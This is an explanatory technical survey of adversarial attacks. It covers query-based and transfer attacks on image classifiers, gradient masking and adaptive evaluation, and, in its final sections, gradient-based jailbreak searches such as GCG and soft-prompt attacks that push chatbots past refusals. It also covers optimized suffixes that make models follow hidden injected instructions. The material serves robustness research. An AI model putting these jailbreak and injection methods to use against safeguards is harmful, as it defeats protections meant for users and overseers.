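Andriushchenko and colleagues also report beating the best open-box attack on one standard benchmark and nearly matching it on another. They tested two well-known networks for handwritten digits, both trained to resist gradient search. They ran their attack 50 times per image with up to 20,000 queries each time, for a total of up to a million queries per image. The attack lowered robust accuracy to 92.58% on a network called TRADES, slightly below the 93.33% that the best open-box attack had reached. On Mądry and colleagues' network, it lowered robust accuracy to 88.25%, just short of the open-box record of 88.13%.

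The Square Attack had a larger advantage on Mądry and colleagues' digit network when the budget limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. Projected gradient descent with 100 random starts reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%, while one run of the Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. A tester with less access can do better here because the network's gradients mislead the search. The Square Attack has since become the gradient-free part of AutoAttack.

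Later work tries to use fewer queries by giving the random search more direction. Each ImageNet image has 999 possible wrong labels, so a search that accepts any of them can scatter the probability taken from the right label among many instead of concentrating it on one. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) proposes committing early to a single wrong label. The gain may be smaller for classifiers with fewer labels, and the tests on defended networks cover only two designs.

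### Searching with labels alone

A tester who sees only the model's outputs learns most near the edge of the failure region, because a small change there produces an error in one direction but not in the opposite one. Output-only attacks therefore start with an image that already causes an error, however different it is from the original photograph, and move it closer to the photograph while keeping the error.

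*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced this approach as the Boundary Attack. To make a classifier mislabel a photograph of a cat, the tester starts with an image of random noise, which the classifier doesn't label "cat". To get the label "dalmatian", the tester starts with a photograph of a dalmatian. Each step moves the image in a random direction that keeps it the same distance from the cat photograph, then moves it slightly closer to the cat photograph. The tester keeps the new image if its label is still wrong, and otherwise goes back and tries another direction.

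The tester adjusts the size of the sideways steps during the search. If the edge of the failure region is nearly flat at the scale of a step, about half of the sideways steps will stay inside the region. If far fewer do, the steps are too long.

The resulting images were about as good as those from open-box searches. On ResNet-50, the median squared change was less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's search and a third more than that of DeepFool, a gradient search that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest edge. When the task was to produce a particular wrong label, Carlini and Wagner's search found smaller changes. The number of network runs differed enormously:

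| Search on ResNet-50 | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7 | 37 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 |

If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, the Boundary Attack used 25 times as much computation as Carlini and Wagner's search and about 15,000 times as much as DeepFool. A tester who only wants a change too small to notice can stop much earlier. In one example, the picture looked clearly like a cat after about 10,000 queries, and the network still classified it as a dalmatian.

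Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models, one that recognizes brands and one that recognizes celebrities, using only the name each model returned. The attack succeeded on the images they show, but most of these images needed much larger changes than those that fooled the ImageNet networks, and some had slightly noticeable noise.

More than a million queries per image is impractical on most public services. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reports that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, and at that rate one image would take 11 hours. The Boundary Attack wastes many of its queries because it simply tries again after a rejected step, while HopSkipJump also uses the information from rejected steps.

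Each round of HopSkipJump has three stages:

1. The tester takes the line between the failing image and the original photograph and repeatedly halves it, keeping the half that contains the edge of the failure region. Ten queries locate the edge to within a thousandth of the line's length.
2. From that point, the tester makes small changes in random directions, 100 in the first round and more in later ones. The tester adds up the directions that keep the failure and subtracts those that lose it. The result approximates the direction of the gradient. The formula is like that of NES, with 1 or −1 in place of the score.
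3. The tester moves the image in that direction, deeper into the failure region, and halves the step if the image no longer fails. The next round starts from there.

After 1,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump's altered images were a median distance of 0.56 from the originals, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. When each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, HopSkipJump succeeded on around 70% of images after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to reach the same rate.

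How HopSkipJump compares with open-box search depends on the task. To produce a particular wrong label on CIFAR-10, it needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match the distance of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner's open-box search achieves. On ImageNet, its distance was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries, against 0.96 for the open-box search. Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump matches the open-box result on ImageNet with 10,000 to 15,000 queries when any wrong label will do, but they set the open-box search a harder task.

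Ilyas and colleagues had earlier measured how losing the scores affects an attack. Their attack on Inception-v3 needed a median of 11,550 queries with all the probabilities, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability, and 2.7 million with the top label alone. The success rate fell from 99.2% to 93.6% and then to 90%. For the label-only attack, they invented a substitute score, the share of slightly altered copies of an image that still get the desired label. Measuring this score takes many queries, which accounts for most of the increase. At a commercial price they quote, $2.40 per thousand queries, the median attack would have cost about $28 with full scores and about $6,500 with labels alone.

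Later methods save queries by measuring less precisely. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by trying both at the same distance from the original photograph, without locating the edge along either. If only one produces an error, that direction is better. In tests on six image classifiers, this raised the success rate within a limited number of queries.

### Attacking a different model

In the third approach, the tester runs an ordinary gradient search on a surrogate model, then tests the real target on the inputs that made the surrogate fail. Inputs that also make the target fail are said to transfer.

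Some testers use a public classifier trained for the same task as the target. Others train a surrogate to copy the target. They have the target label a small set of images and train the surrogate on those labels. They then use the surrogate's gradients to make altered images near the points where its label changes, have the target label those, and train again. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did this with 150 initial images and five rounds of additions, as a comparison for ZOO. If each round doubles the set, as in the usual version of the method, training the surrogate takes a few thousand queries. The tester can then attack any number of images without querying the target again.

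Two networks can fail on the same inputs even though their weights differ. In the linear example, suppose the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the target's for 90% of the input values. A full step along the surrogate's signs then moves 9,000 values the right way and 1,000 the wrong way. The target's margin falls by 0.8 and reaches zero, so the image fails on the target as well. At 60% agreement, the margin falls by only 0.2. That isn't enough to make this image fail, but it is more than twice the drop from 200 queries with random directions, and it needs no queries for that image.

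Networks trained on similar pictures plausibly rely on similar patterns, which would make their gradients agree more often than chance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues mention a related explanation, that networks generalize well and behave almost linearly in the features they extract. Neither explanation of transfer is established.

In the ZOO experiments, transfer was much weaker than direct search. The surrogate had the same design as the target, which should help. Yet Carlini and Wagner's search on the surrogate produced errors in the target for only 33.3% of handwritten digits and 25.3% of CIFAR-10 images, while the same search on the target succeeded every time. The fast gradient sign method transferred better, at 40.6% and 76.1%, but it could change each pixel value by up to 0.4, which is a very large change.

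Attacks that aim for a particular wrong label are harder to transfer, because both networks may misclassify the input but assign it different labels. On CIFAR-10, transferred attacks of this kind succeeded 5.3% of the time with Carlini and Wagner's search and 11.5% with the fast gradient sign method, while ZOO succeeded 96.8% of the time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues didn't train a surrogate for ImageNet because they considered it impractical.

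Testers can make success more likely by continuing the search after the surrogate has failed, until the wrong label leads by a wide gap. The input may then still cause a failure in a target whose failure region has a slightly different edge. Chen, Zhang and colleagues required a gap of 20 in raw scores for their transfer tests. Testers can also attack several surrogates at once, since an input that makes them all fail is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Brendel and colleagues cite earlier work in which this raised the success rate to as much as 100% in some settings.

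Transfer can also fail completely on a target that has no real resistance. Uesato and colleagues studied a defence that cleans up each ImageNet photograph with a second network before passing it to the classifier. The defence had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 closed-box attacks. The defended system still correctly classified 75% of images altered to fool the classifier alone. When they ran projected gradient descent through both networks, with the same limit of 2/255, accuracy fell to 0%. The classifier was the same in both tests, so even a surrogate that shares most of the target's weights can miss nearly all of its failures.

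*How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that image compression, which many services apply automatically, can greatly weaken adversarial examples. It also describes transfer attacks as less effective than direct closed-box attacks.

A tester can combine queries to the target with gradients from a surrogate model. A version of the Boundary Attack described by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright uses the surrogate's gradient to choose which random steps to try first, and the target's answers to choose which to keep. It needs far fewer queries than the original attack, as long as the surrogate resembles the target.

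## When the gradient misleads the tester

In one test on Mądry and colleagues' digit network, projected gradient descent found far fewer failures than the Square Attack, a closed-box method. An open-box tester should never do worse than a closed-box one, because anyone who can compute gradients can also run a closed-box search. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, therefore treat better closed-box results as a sign that the open-box search has gone wrong. The usual reason is gradient masking, which makes gradients useless for finding failures the network still has.

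This argument applies to testers, not to individual search programs. Projected gradient descent doesn't include the Square Attack, so a tester who runs only projected gradient descent gains nothing from being able to run the Square Attack too. Running both takes more computing time, so a tester with little of it may have to choose one.

Even when nothing is wrong, it is normal for a closed-box search to succeed on a few images where the open-box search fails, because two good searches tend to miss different images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends comparing the searches image by image and examining those where only the closed-box search succeeded. A worse result from the closed-box search proves much less than a better one, because both searches may have missed most of the failures.

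### A rounding step that hides a failure

The miniature network from the first section has the margin m = 5.5x₁ − 2.5x₂ near the input (1, 2), where the margin is 0.5. Suppose a developer rounds each input to the nearest 0.1 before passing it to the network. If the tester lowers x₁ to 0.99, the system rounds it back to 1.0 and the margin stays at 0.5. The same happens after any small change to either input, so the gradient is (0, 0). No gradient exists at the points where the rounded value jumps, such as x₁ = 0.95, but it is (0, 0) everywhere else, so a gradient search never leaves its starting point.

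The rounding also creates new failures. Suppose the tester can change each input by at most 0.06. Without rounding, the lowest margin the tester can reach is 0.5 − 5.5 × 0.06 − 2.5 × 0.06 = 0.02, so every permitted input passes. With rounding, the tester can submit (0.94, 2.06), which the system rounds to (0.9, 2.1), and the margin is −0.3.

A closed-box tester can measure the slope despite the rounding by making larger changes. Raising x₁ by 0.1 gives a margin of 1.05 and lowering it by 0.1 gives −0.05, so the measured slope is 1.10 / 0.2 = 5.5, the same as without rounding. With ZOO's changes of 0.0001, the closed-box tester would also measure a slope of zero.

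### What makes gradients useless

Rounding is a non-differentiable step, so its output jumps or stays flat instead of changing smoothly. JPEG compression contains such a step, and some defences add one on purpose. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1111110000.

Other defences change the image or the network at random on every run, so a gradient computed on one run may be wrong for the next. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes systems that pick one of several networks at random for each query. Ordinary gradient search still worked well when the networks shared a design, because the same altered image fooled all of them.

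Very long computations can also make the gradient unusable, because the backward pass multiplies the rates of change of successive steps. If each of 200 steps halves the gradient, the result is about 10⁻⁶⁰, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. If each step doubles it, the result is too large to store.

When a network gives one label a probability close to 1, the usual training loss flattens, as Carlini and Wagner found. A developer can cause this without changing any predicted labels. If a network scores a photograph 4.1 for "cat" and 3.9 for "dog", multiplying all scores by 1,000 widens the gap from 0.2 to 200. The probability of "dog" falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, the computer rounds it to zero, and the gradient of the loss vanishes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published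 CIFAR-10 network with nearly all its gradient entries at zero for this reason. Dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make the search for failures work much better.

Masking can also arise unintentionally, even when every step is smooth. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports strong masking in fully differentiable networks. Training against one-step attacks can also cause masking, because the network may learn to produce gradients that point in directions that don't help the attacker.

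### Two repairs

When one operation blocks the gradient, the tester can replace that operation with a smooth stand-in during the backward pass only. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation. In the rounding example, the simplest stand-in is a function that returns its input unchanged. The backward pass then gives a gradient of (5.5, −2.5), and the tester lowers x₁ and raises x₂ in steps of 0.02. After the first two steps, the rounded input is still (1.0, 2.0) and the margin is still 0.5. The third step reaches (0.94, 2.06), and the system fails.

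The tester has to keep the real rounding in the forward pass, or the search will attack a different system. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, the attack was many times weaker on one defence and completely ineffective on another.

Testers can counter randomness by averaging the gradients from many runs, a method called expectation over transformation. If the noise is ten times as large as the true gradient entry, averaging over 100 runs shrinks the noise to the same size as the entry and raises the share of correct signs from about 54% to about 84%. Fewer runs may be enough in practice. Athalye and colleagues used ten runs per step against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, and reduced its accuracy to 0%.

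### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers reported that their defences resisted attackers with full access, but none proved it mathematically. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the repaired attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The table lists four of those six and their accuracy under attack.

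| Defence | Obstacle to the gradient | Developers' own attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Non-differentiable step | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the picture from clean patches | Non-differentiable step and randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards the training data | Very long computation | 46% | 9% |

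The developers of the resizing defence had considered an attack over more of the random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Averaging made such an attack practical. Athalye and colleagues counted an image as a failure only if the system got it wrong ten times out of ten, and accuracy still fell to zero.

For thermometer encoding, the developers had also reported a stronger version with adversarial training, which kept 80% accuracy under their open-box attack. The repaired attack reduced that to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had been trained against a weak attack and had learned to resist only that one. The developers' own results included a sign that the attack was weak, because images transferred from another network had reduced accuracy more, to 67%.

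The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower their reported accuracy.

### The same failures, found without gradients

In the same month, Uesato and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, mainly by using SPSA, a search method that needs only scores. They define a system's "obscurity" to a given search as the difference between its true worst-case loss and the worst loss that search can find. The true worst-case loss is usually unknown, but any stronger search can be used to calculate a minimum for this difference.

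For a classifier that first compresses each ImageNet photograph as a JPEG, adversarial images transferred from the undefended network reduced accuracy to 15%, and SPSA reduced it to 0%. For a version of PixelDefend, the best earlier attack reduced accuracy to 75%, and SPSA reduced it to 10%. Athalye and colleagues reached 9% with a stand-in gradient at about the same budget. They used a different implementation, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the agreement makes it unlikely that PixelDefend has much real resistance.

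Uesato and colleagues also examined a detector that flags images to which it assigns low probability. It caught 99.7% of failing inputs while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary images. They then searched for misclassified images to which the detector assigned high probability, and it caught none. The gradients had worked in the earlier search too, but that search had not targeted the detector. A search designed against a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

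### AutoAttack

Designing an adaptive attack takes skill and time, and developers have little incentive to break their own defences. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone can run without tuning. It consists of four attacks:

- projected gradient descent on the usual training loss, with an automatic step size
- the same search on a loss that ignores the scale of the scores
- FAB, a gradient search for the smallest change that causes an error
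- the Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries

An image counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds.

The automatic step size starts at twice the budget. The program halves it when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best image so far. The second loss deals with saturated outputs by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 4.1, 3.9 and 1.1, the result is 0.2 / 3.0, or about 0.07, and multiplying all three scores by 1,000 doesn't change it. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.48% after the search with the usual loss and 0.00% with the second loss.

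Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers on defences. The accuracy they measured was lower than the papers had reported for all but one network, where it was 0.03 percentage points higher. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight.

The Square Attack was the best single attack, or tied for best, on all nine networks for handwritten digits. One of these networks has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The best gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 94.88%, the Square Attack to 93.97%, and AutoAttack, which combines all four attacks, to 93.96%. AutoAttack's estimate is therefore at most 0.64 points above the true value.

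On larger images, the gradient attacks usually found more failures. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes its output discontinuous. FAB found no failures on this network, and the best gradient attack reduced accuracy to 32.34%, but the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%.

### The warning signs

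Athalye and colleagues list several results that should make a tester suspect masked gradients:

- A closed-box attack finds more failures than the gradient attack.
- A search with one step finds more failures than a search with many.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds failures where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more failures.
- An unlimited budget doesn't lead to failure on every image.

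The last sign is the easiest to interpret. A tester who can change an image without limit can turn any photograph into plain grey or a picture of something else, so a search that still leaves some images correctly classified must be stuck. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a 2025 study of voting, one many-step search left a network with 16% accuracy even with no limit on the change to each pixel.

Taking more gradient steps should uncover more failures at first and then stop helping. The search is probably stuck if many steps do no better than one, and it stopped too early if doubling the steps still turns up new failures. Carlini and colleagues say that gradient attacks on small or medium-sized photographs generally settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they mention cases that needed a million.

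These checks are also used on models other than neural networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses SPSA to look for masking in kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to stored training examples.

A tester can also check the search directly by planting a failure. In the binarization test from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), the tester retrains the network's last layer so that every test image has a nearby input with a different label, then runs the attack on the altered network. If the attack can't find a planted failure, an unsuccessful attack on the original network is little evidence that the network is robust.

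### A network that passes the checks

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, add a small module that weakens some of a network's internal activations. They ran three checks for masked gradients. Accuracy fell as the number of steps rose from 1 to 200, it fell as the budget rose from 2/255 to 64/255, and the Square Attack was the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks. The network passed all three, but the benefit of the module depends heavily on which search measures it. These are the accuracies for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255:

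| Search | Without module | With module | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps | 47.51% | 57.01% | 9.50 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, 30 steps | 48.19% | 52.33% | 4.14 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 47.28% | 3.00 |

About two-thirds of the gain disappears under AutoAttack. With the module, 30 steps of Carlini and Wagner's attack find more failures than 100 steps of the standard search, but without it the standard search does slightly better. The module may therefore make the usual training loss a worse guide for the search, which would be a mild form of masking. The checks can't detect this because they only show whether a stronger setting finds more failures, and even a poor search can find more with more steps.

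Gonçalves and colleagues report all these figures, and the remaining 3 points may be a real improvement. A firmer answer would require an adaptive attack, such as one that searches on a copy of the network with the module switched off, then tries the results on the network with the module on.

### When AutoAttack misses the failures too

A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack without adversarial training. It makes noisy copies of each image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers using a rule called CrossMax. Its gradients also looked meaningful. A search that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced visibly cat-like features, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness.

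In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first ran the planted-failure test, which the original attack passed only 60% of the time. They then improved the attack in stages, using 100 test images. Plain projected gradient descent with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0%. Searching on a copy that replaced CrossMax with a simple average and then transferring the results reduced it to 32.6%. Averaging over the noise brought it to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss brought it to 11.3%.

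The Square Attack, the gradient-free search in AutoAttack, didn't reveal the problem. Carlini and colleagues had warned that randomized systems are the kind that most often defeats gradient-free searches, because a change in the score may come from the noise rather than from the tester's change to the image.

Developers can also mislead a closed-box search on purpose. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defence that shapes what attackers can infer about the gradient from the scores, and adds about 15% to the computing time per image. Against such a defence, a closed-box attack that uses scores may do worse than a gradient attack even if the gradients are masked, in which case the first warning sign would not appear.

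Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past 13 published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all 13, and the researchers conclude that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

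Adaptive attacks can contain mistakes as well. In the first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues, a bug in the attack let the changes to an image grow to ten times the permitted size. The developer of the defence discovered the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images to disk and used a separate program to check the size of each change and run the original defence on the images.

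## Using gradients when the input is text

Projected gradient descent alters a photograph by changing every pixel a little at a time. A tester can't change a sentence this way, because there is no continuous range of words between "good" and "fine". The tester has to replace whole words, and can use the gradient only to guess which replacements are worth trying.

### Why text has no small steps

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which for Llama 2 contains 32,000. For each token in the prompt, the model first looks up an embedding, a list of numbers set during training. In the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. Everything after the lookup is ordinary arithmetic, so a backward pass can compute how fast the margin changes with each number in each embedding.

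Only 32,000 points in this 4,096-dimensional space belong to tokens. A small step away from the embedding of "good" reaches a point that matches no token, and the nearest token is usually still "good". *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes this problem in a search for the text prompt behind a given picture. Small random steps often led back to the same token, so the search picks random replacement tokens instead. A defence that rounds its inputs cancels small changes in the same way.

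### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how to use the gradient anyway. Let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to the embedding at one position. Replacing the old token there with a new one changes each embedding number by a known amount, and g gives the rate at which the margin responds. Multiplying each change by its rate and adding up the results gives

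predicted change in margin = g · (e_new − e_old)

where e_old and e_new are the two embeddings and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". This is the same linear estimate that the fast gradient sign method relies on, except that the step is a jump from one token to another.

Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly labels a film review containing the word "good" as positive, with a margin of 0.6. Each embedding here has only two entries, to keep the numbers readable. The embedding of "good" is (1.0, 0.5), and the gradient at that position is (0.8, −0.4). The tester wants to replace "good" with a mild substitute that makes the classifier wrongly label the review as negative.

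| Replacement | Embedding | Difference from "good" | Predicted change | Predicted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (1.3, 0.3) | (0.3, −0.2) | +0.32 | 0.92 |
| decent | (0.6, 0.7) | (−0.4, 0.2) | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| fine | (0.2, 0.9) | (−0.8, 0.4) | −0.80 | −0.20 |

The tester would try "fine" first.

One backward pass yields the gradient at every position, which is enough to rank every possible single swap. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 such swaps. If embeddings have 4,096 numbers, ranking them takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, fewer than a model with seven billion weights needs to process a single token. *CamoDocs* (2026) points out that without the gradient, the tester would need a forward pass for every word in the vocabulary to cover just one position.

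The formula has uses outside the search for failures. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies it to a model that scores whole answers, to estimate how much each token contributed to the score.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly tested a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. Their search keeps the ten most promising sets of edits at each stage and may change up to 10% of the characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence. In one example, changing a single letter of the word "mood" changed the classifier's label for an article about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech". A search that tried random character changes and kept the useful ones did much worse. Training the classifier on failing inputs produced with the gradient cut the gradient search's success rate from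 98% to 69%, while training on random character changes cut it only to 96%.

Replacing a word, unlike changing a letter, often alters what a person understands. So when Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a classifier that reads whole words, they allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. They found failing inputs for only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. This may reflect the strict rules as much as the strength of the classifier. Testers of chatbots usually avoid the problem by leaving the user's request unchanged and adding a block of tokens after it, which the search can fill with anything, including gibberish.

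### Why the ranking is rough

When the tester runs the edited reviews, the real margin might be 0.10 for "fine" and −0.05 for "decent", so only "decent", the lower-ranked word, causes the failure. The gradient describes how the margin changes close to "good", and neither word is very close. "Fine" ranked first only because it is twice as far away in the same direction, where the estimate is less reliable.

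*TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a related weakness. The formula gives a token a higher score for being farther away as well as for lying in a good direction, so a distant token can outrank one in a better direction. Ranking tokens first by direction raised the success rate and reduced the number of steps.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured the quality of the ranking on a harmless task. They searched for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One such feature responds to the Marvel films. When they drew candidates from the top 1,024 tokens at a position, swapping in a token ranked near the top was hardly more likely to help than swapping in one near the bottom, although the largest gains were concentrated near the top. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked ones did help more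 often. The estimate also consistently undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

The ranking is therefore good enough for a shortlist, but the tester still has to run the candidates to find out which work.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

The best-known search of this kind is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced to make chatbots answer requests they should refuse. GCG chooses 20 tokens to add after the request. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to help. The paper uses this loss as a numerical stand-in for compliance because a model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to comply.

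Each step of the search has four parts:

1. Rank. One forward and one backward pass give the estimated effect of every swap, and the search shortlists the most promising tokens for each position.
2. Sample. It draws 512 candidates at random from the shortlists. Each candidate differs from the current text by one token.
3. Check. It runs the model on all 512 and computes their real losses.
4. Keep. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the current text, even if it is slightly worse than the text it replaces.

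The original budget was 500 steps, or 256,000 candidate runs for one request. Checking every swap at every step would have taken 320 million runs. Almost all the computation goes into the third part, and computing the gradient takes less than 1%.

Zou and colleagues built GCG from an earlier method, AutoPrompt, which also checks gradient-ranked candidates but picks one position in advance at each step. GCG spreads its 512 candidates across all 20 positions, which greatly improved results for the same amount of computation. When the task was to make the model output an exact string, AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of 100 strings with the chatbot Vicuna-7B and 3% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, while GCG succeeded on 88% and 57%. *GlitchMiner* (2024) observes that both methods use large batches to make up for inaccurate gradient estimates. Its own method searches for tokens that a model handles wrongly.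 It stays among nearby tokens, where the estimate is more accurate, so it needs fewer checks.

### Replacing the gradient with chance

Since the search checks every candidate anyway, random candidates might work just as well. Suppose 1% of all single swaps would lower the loss. A random batch of 512 swaps would then contain about five that do, with a 0.6% chance of containing none.

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, compared two versions of a search on models trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents they process. Each version looked for 20 tokens that would make the model follow such an instruction. One drew its candidates from gradient-based shortlists, as GCG does, and the other drew them at random. Both started from the same text and ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step. Over 50 examples, the average difference between their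 best losses was close to zero, and each reached the lower loss about equally often. Large differences on single examples shrank after averaging over several runs, so luck explains most of them.

In that setting the tester gained nothing measurable from the gradient. The result may not hold for ordinary models, because developers had trained these models to resist such attacks, and this kind of training can make gradients less informative. Pandya and colleagues think the gradient didn't help because the loss changes too irregularly from one text to the next. In experiments by Cardoso and colleagues on an undefended model, the gradient carried some information, but GCG beat a gradient-free search on only 56% of 486 features. A method that combined the two beat GCG on 70%.

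An approximate gradient can also be enough. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, skip the backward pass and predict its result from the activations that the model computes on the way forward. The predictor is a linear formula fitted to examples of activations and true gradients. They used it for the ranking step of GCG and left the checking step unchanged. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the success rates were nearly the same:

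| Model | GCG with true gradients | GCG with predicted gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The version with predicted gradients processed 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second. The gradient takes up so little of the computation in the original GCG that a speedup this large probably depends on checking far fewer candidates per step. A tester also needs real gradients to fit the predictor, and has to refit it for a different model or kind of request, so the method makes open-box testing faster but still requires gradient access.

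These results don't show whether the ranking itself matters, because the random baseline submitted one block of random tokens per request and did no search.

### Treating text as if it were continuous

Another approach, called continuous relaxation, searches over mixtures of tokens. At each position, the tester gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and feeds the model the weighted average of the embeddings. The weights can change by small amounts, so the tester can run an ordinary gradient search on all positions at once. At the end, the tester replaces each mixture with the token that has the largest weight.

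Rounding to a single word can lose the failure that the search found. Suppose the search on the film review ends with 60% "fine" and 40% "decent". This mixture has the embedding (0.36, 0.82) and a margin of −0.1. Rounding gives "fine", which has a margin of 0.10, so the failure is gone. Zou and colleagues tested two early relaxations, PEZ and GBDA, on the task of producing exact strings, and neither succeeded on any string with either chatbot.

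Later methods try to keep the mixtures close to real text. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) adds a projection that limits how evenly the weights may be spread, which pushes each position towards a single token. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that the rounding error stays large even with this projection, and adds a penalty for the gap between the mixture and its rounded version. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) extends that work. The method multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on its gradient, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. After every step it rounds the mixture, runs the model on the resulting real tokens, much as GCG does for each candidate, and keeps the best result so far.

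Even rounded tokens may change when someone types them as text. A search might choose the tokens "un" and "able", but the model's software may turn the typed word "unable" into one token. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by converting the tokens to text and back before evaluating them.

Relaxations are no longer clearly weaker than swapping tokens. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents a library of 33 published search methods and had them write better ones, all tested with the same amount of computation. One task was to make Qwen-2.5-7B output random strings of ten tokens. The strongest published method, a descendant of GCG, reached an average loss of 4.02, or 2.45 after automatic tuning. The best method written by Claude Opus 4.6 was based on a relaxation called ADC and reached 0.26. On a second task, against a model that screens messages for safety,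 the agent's two best methods came from the GCG family instead.

### Searching over embeddings directly

Someone who runs the model on their own machine can feed in any embeddings they like instead of text. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) place a few vectors after the user's request and adjust them with signed gradient steps, as in projected gradient descent but with no limit on the size of the change. In a model like Llama-2-7B, each position gives the search 4,096 numbers to adjust, whereas a text token must be one of 32,000 in the vocabulary.

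Optimizing the vectors separately for each harmful request got past the refusals of three chatbots on every request at least once during the search. The lowest success rate for any setting was 99.4%, for Vicuna with one free vector. An answer counted as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so some of these answers may have been useless. The searches needed orders of magnitude less computation than earlier attacks on text.

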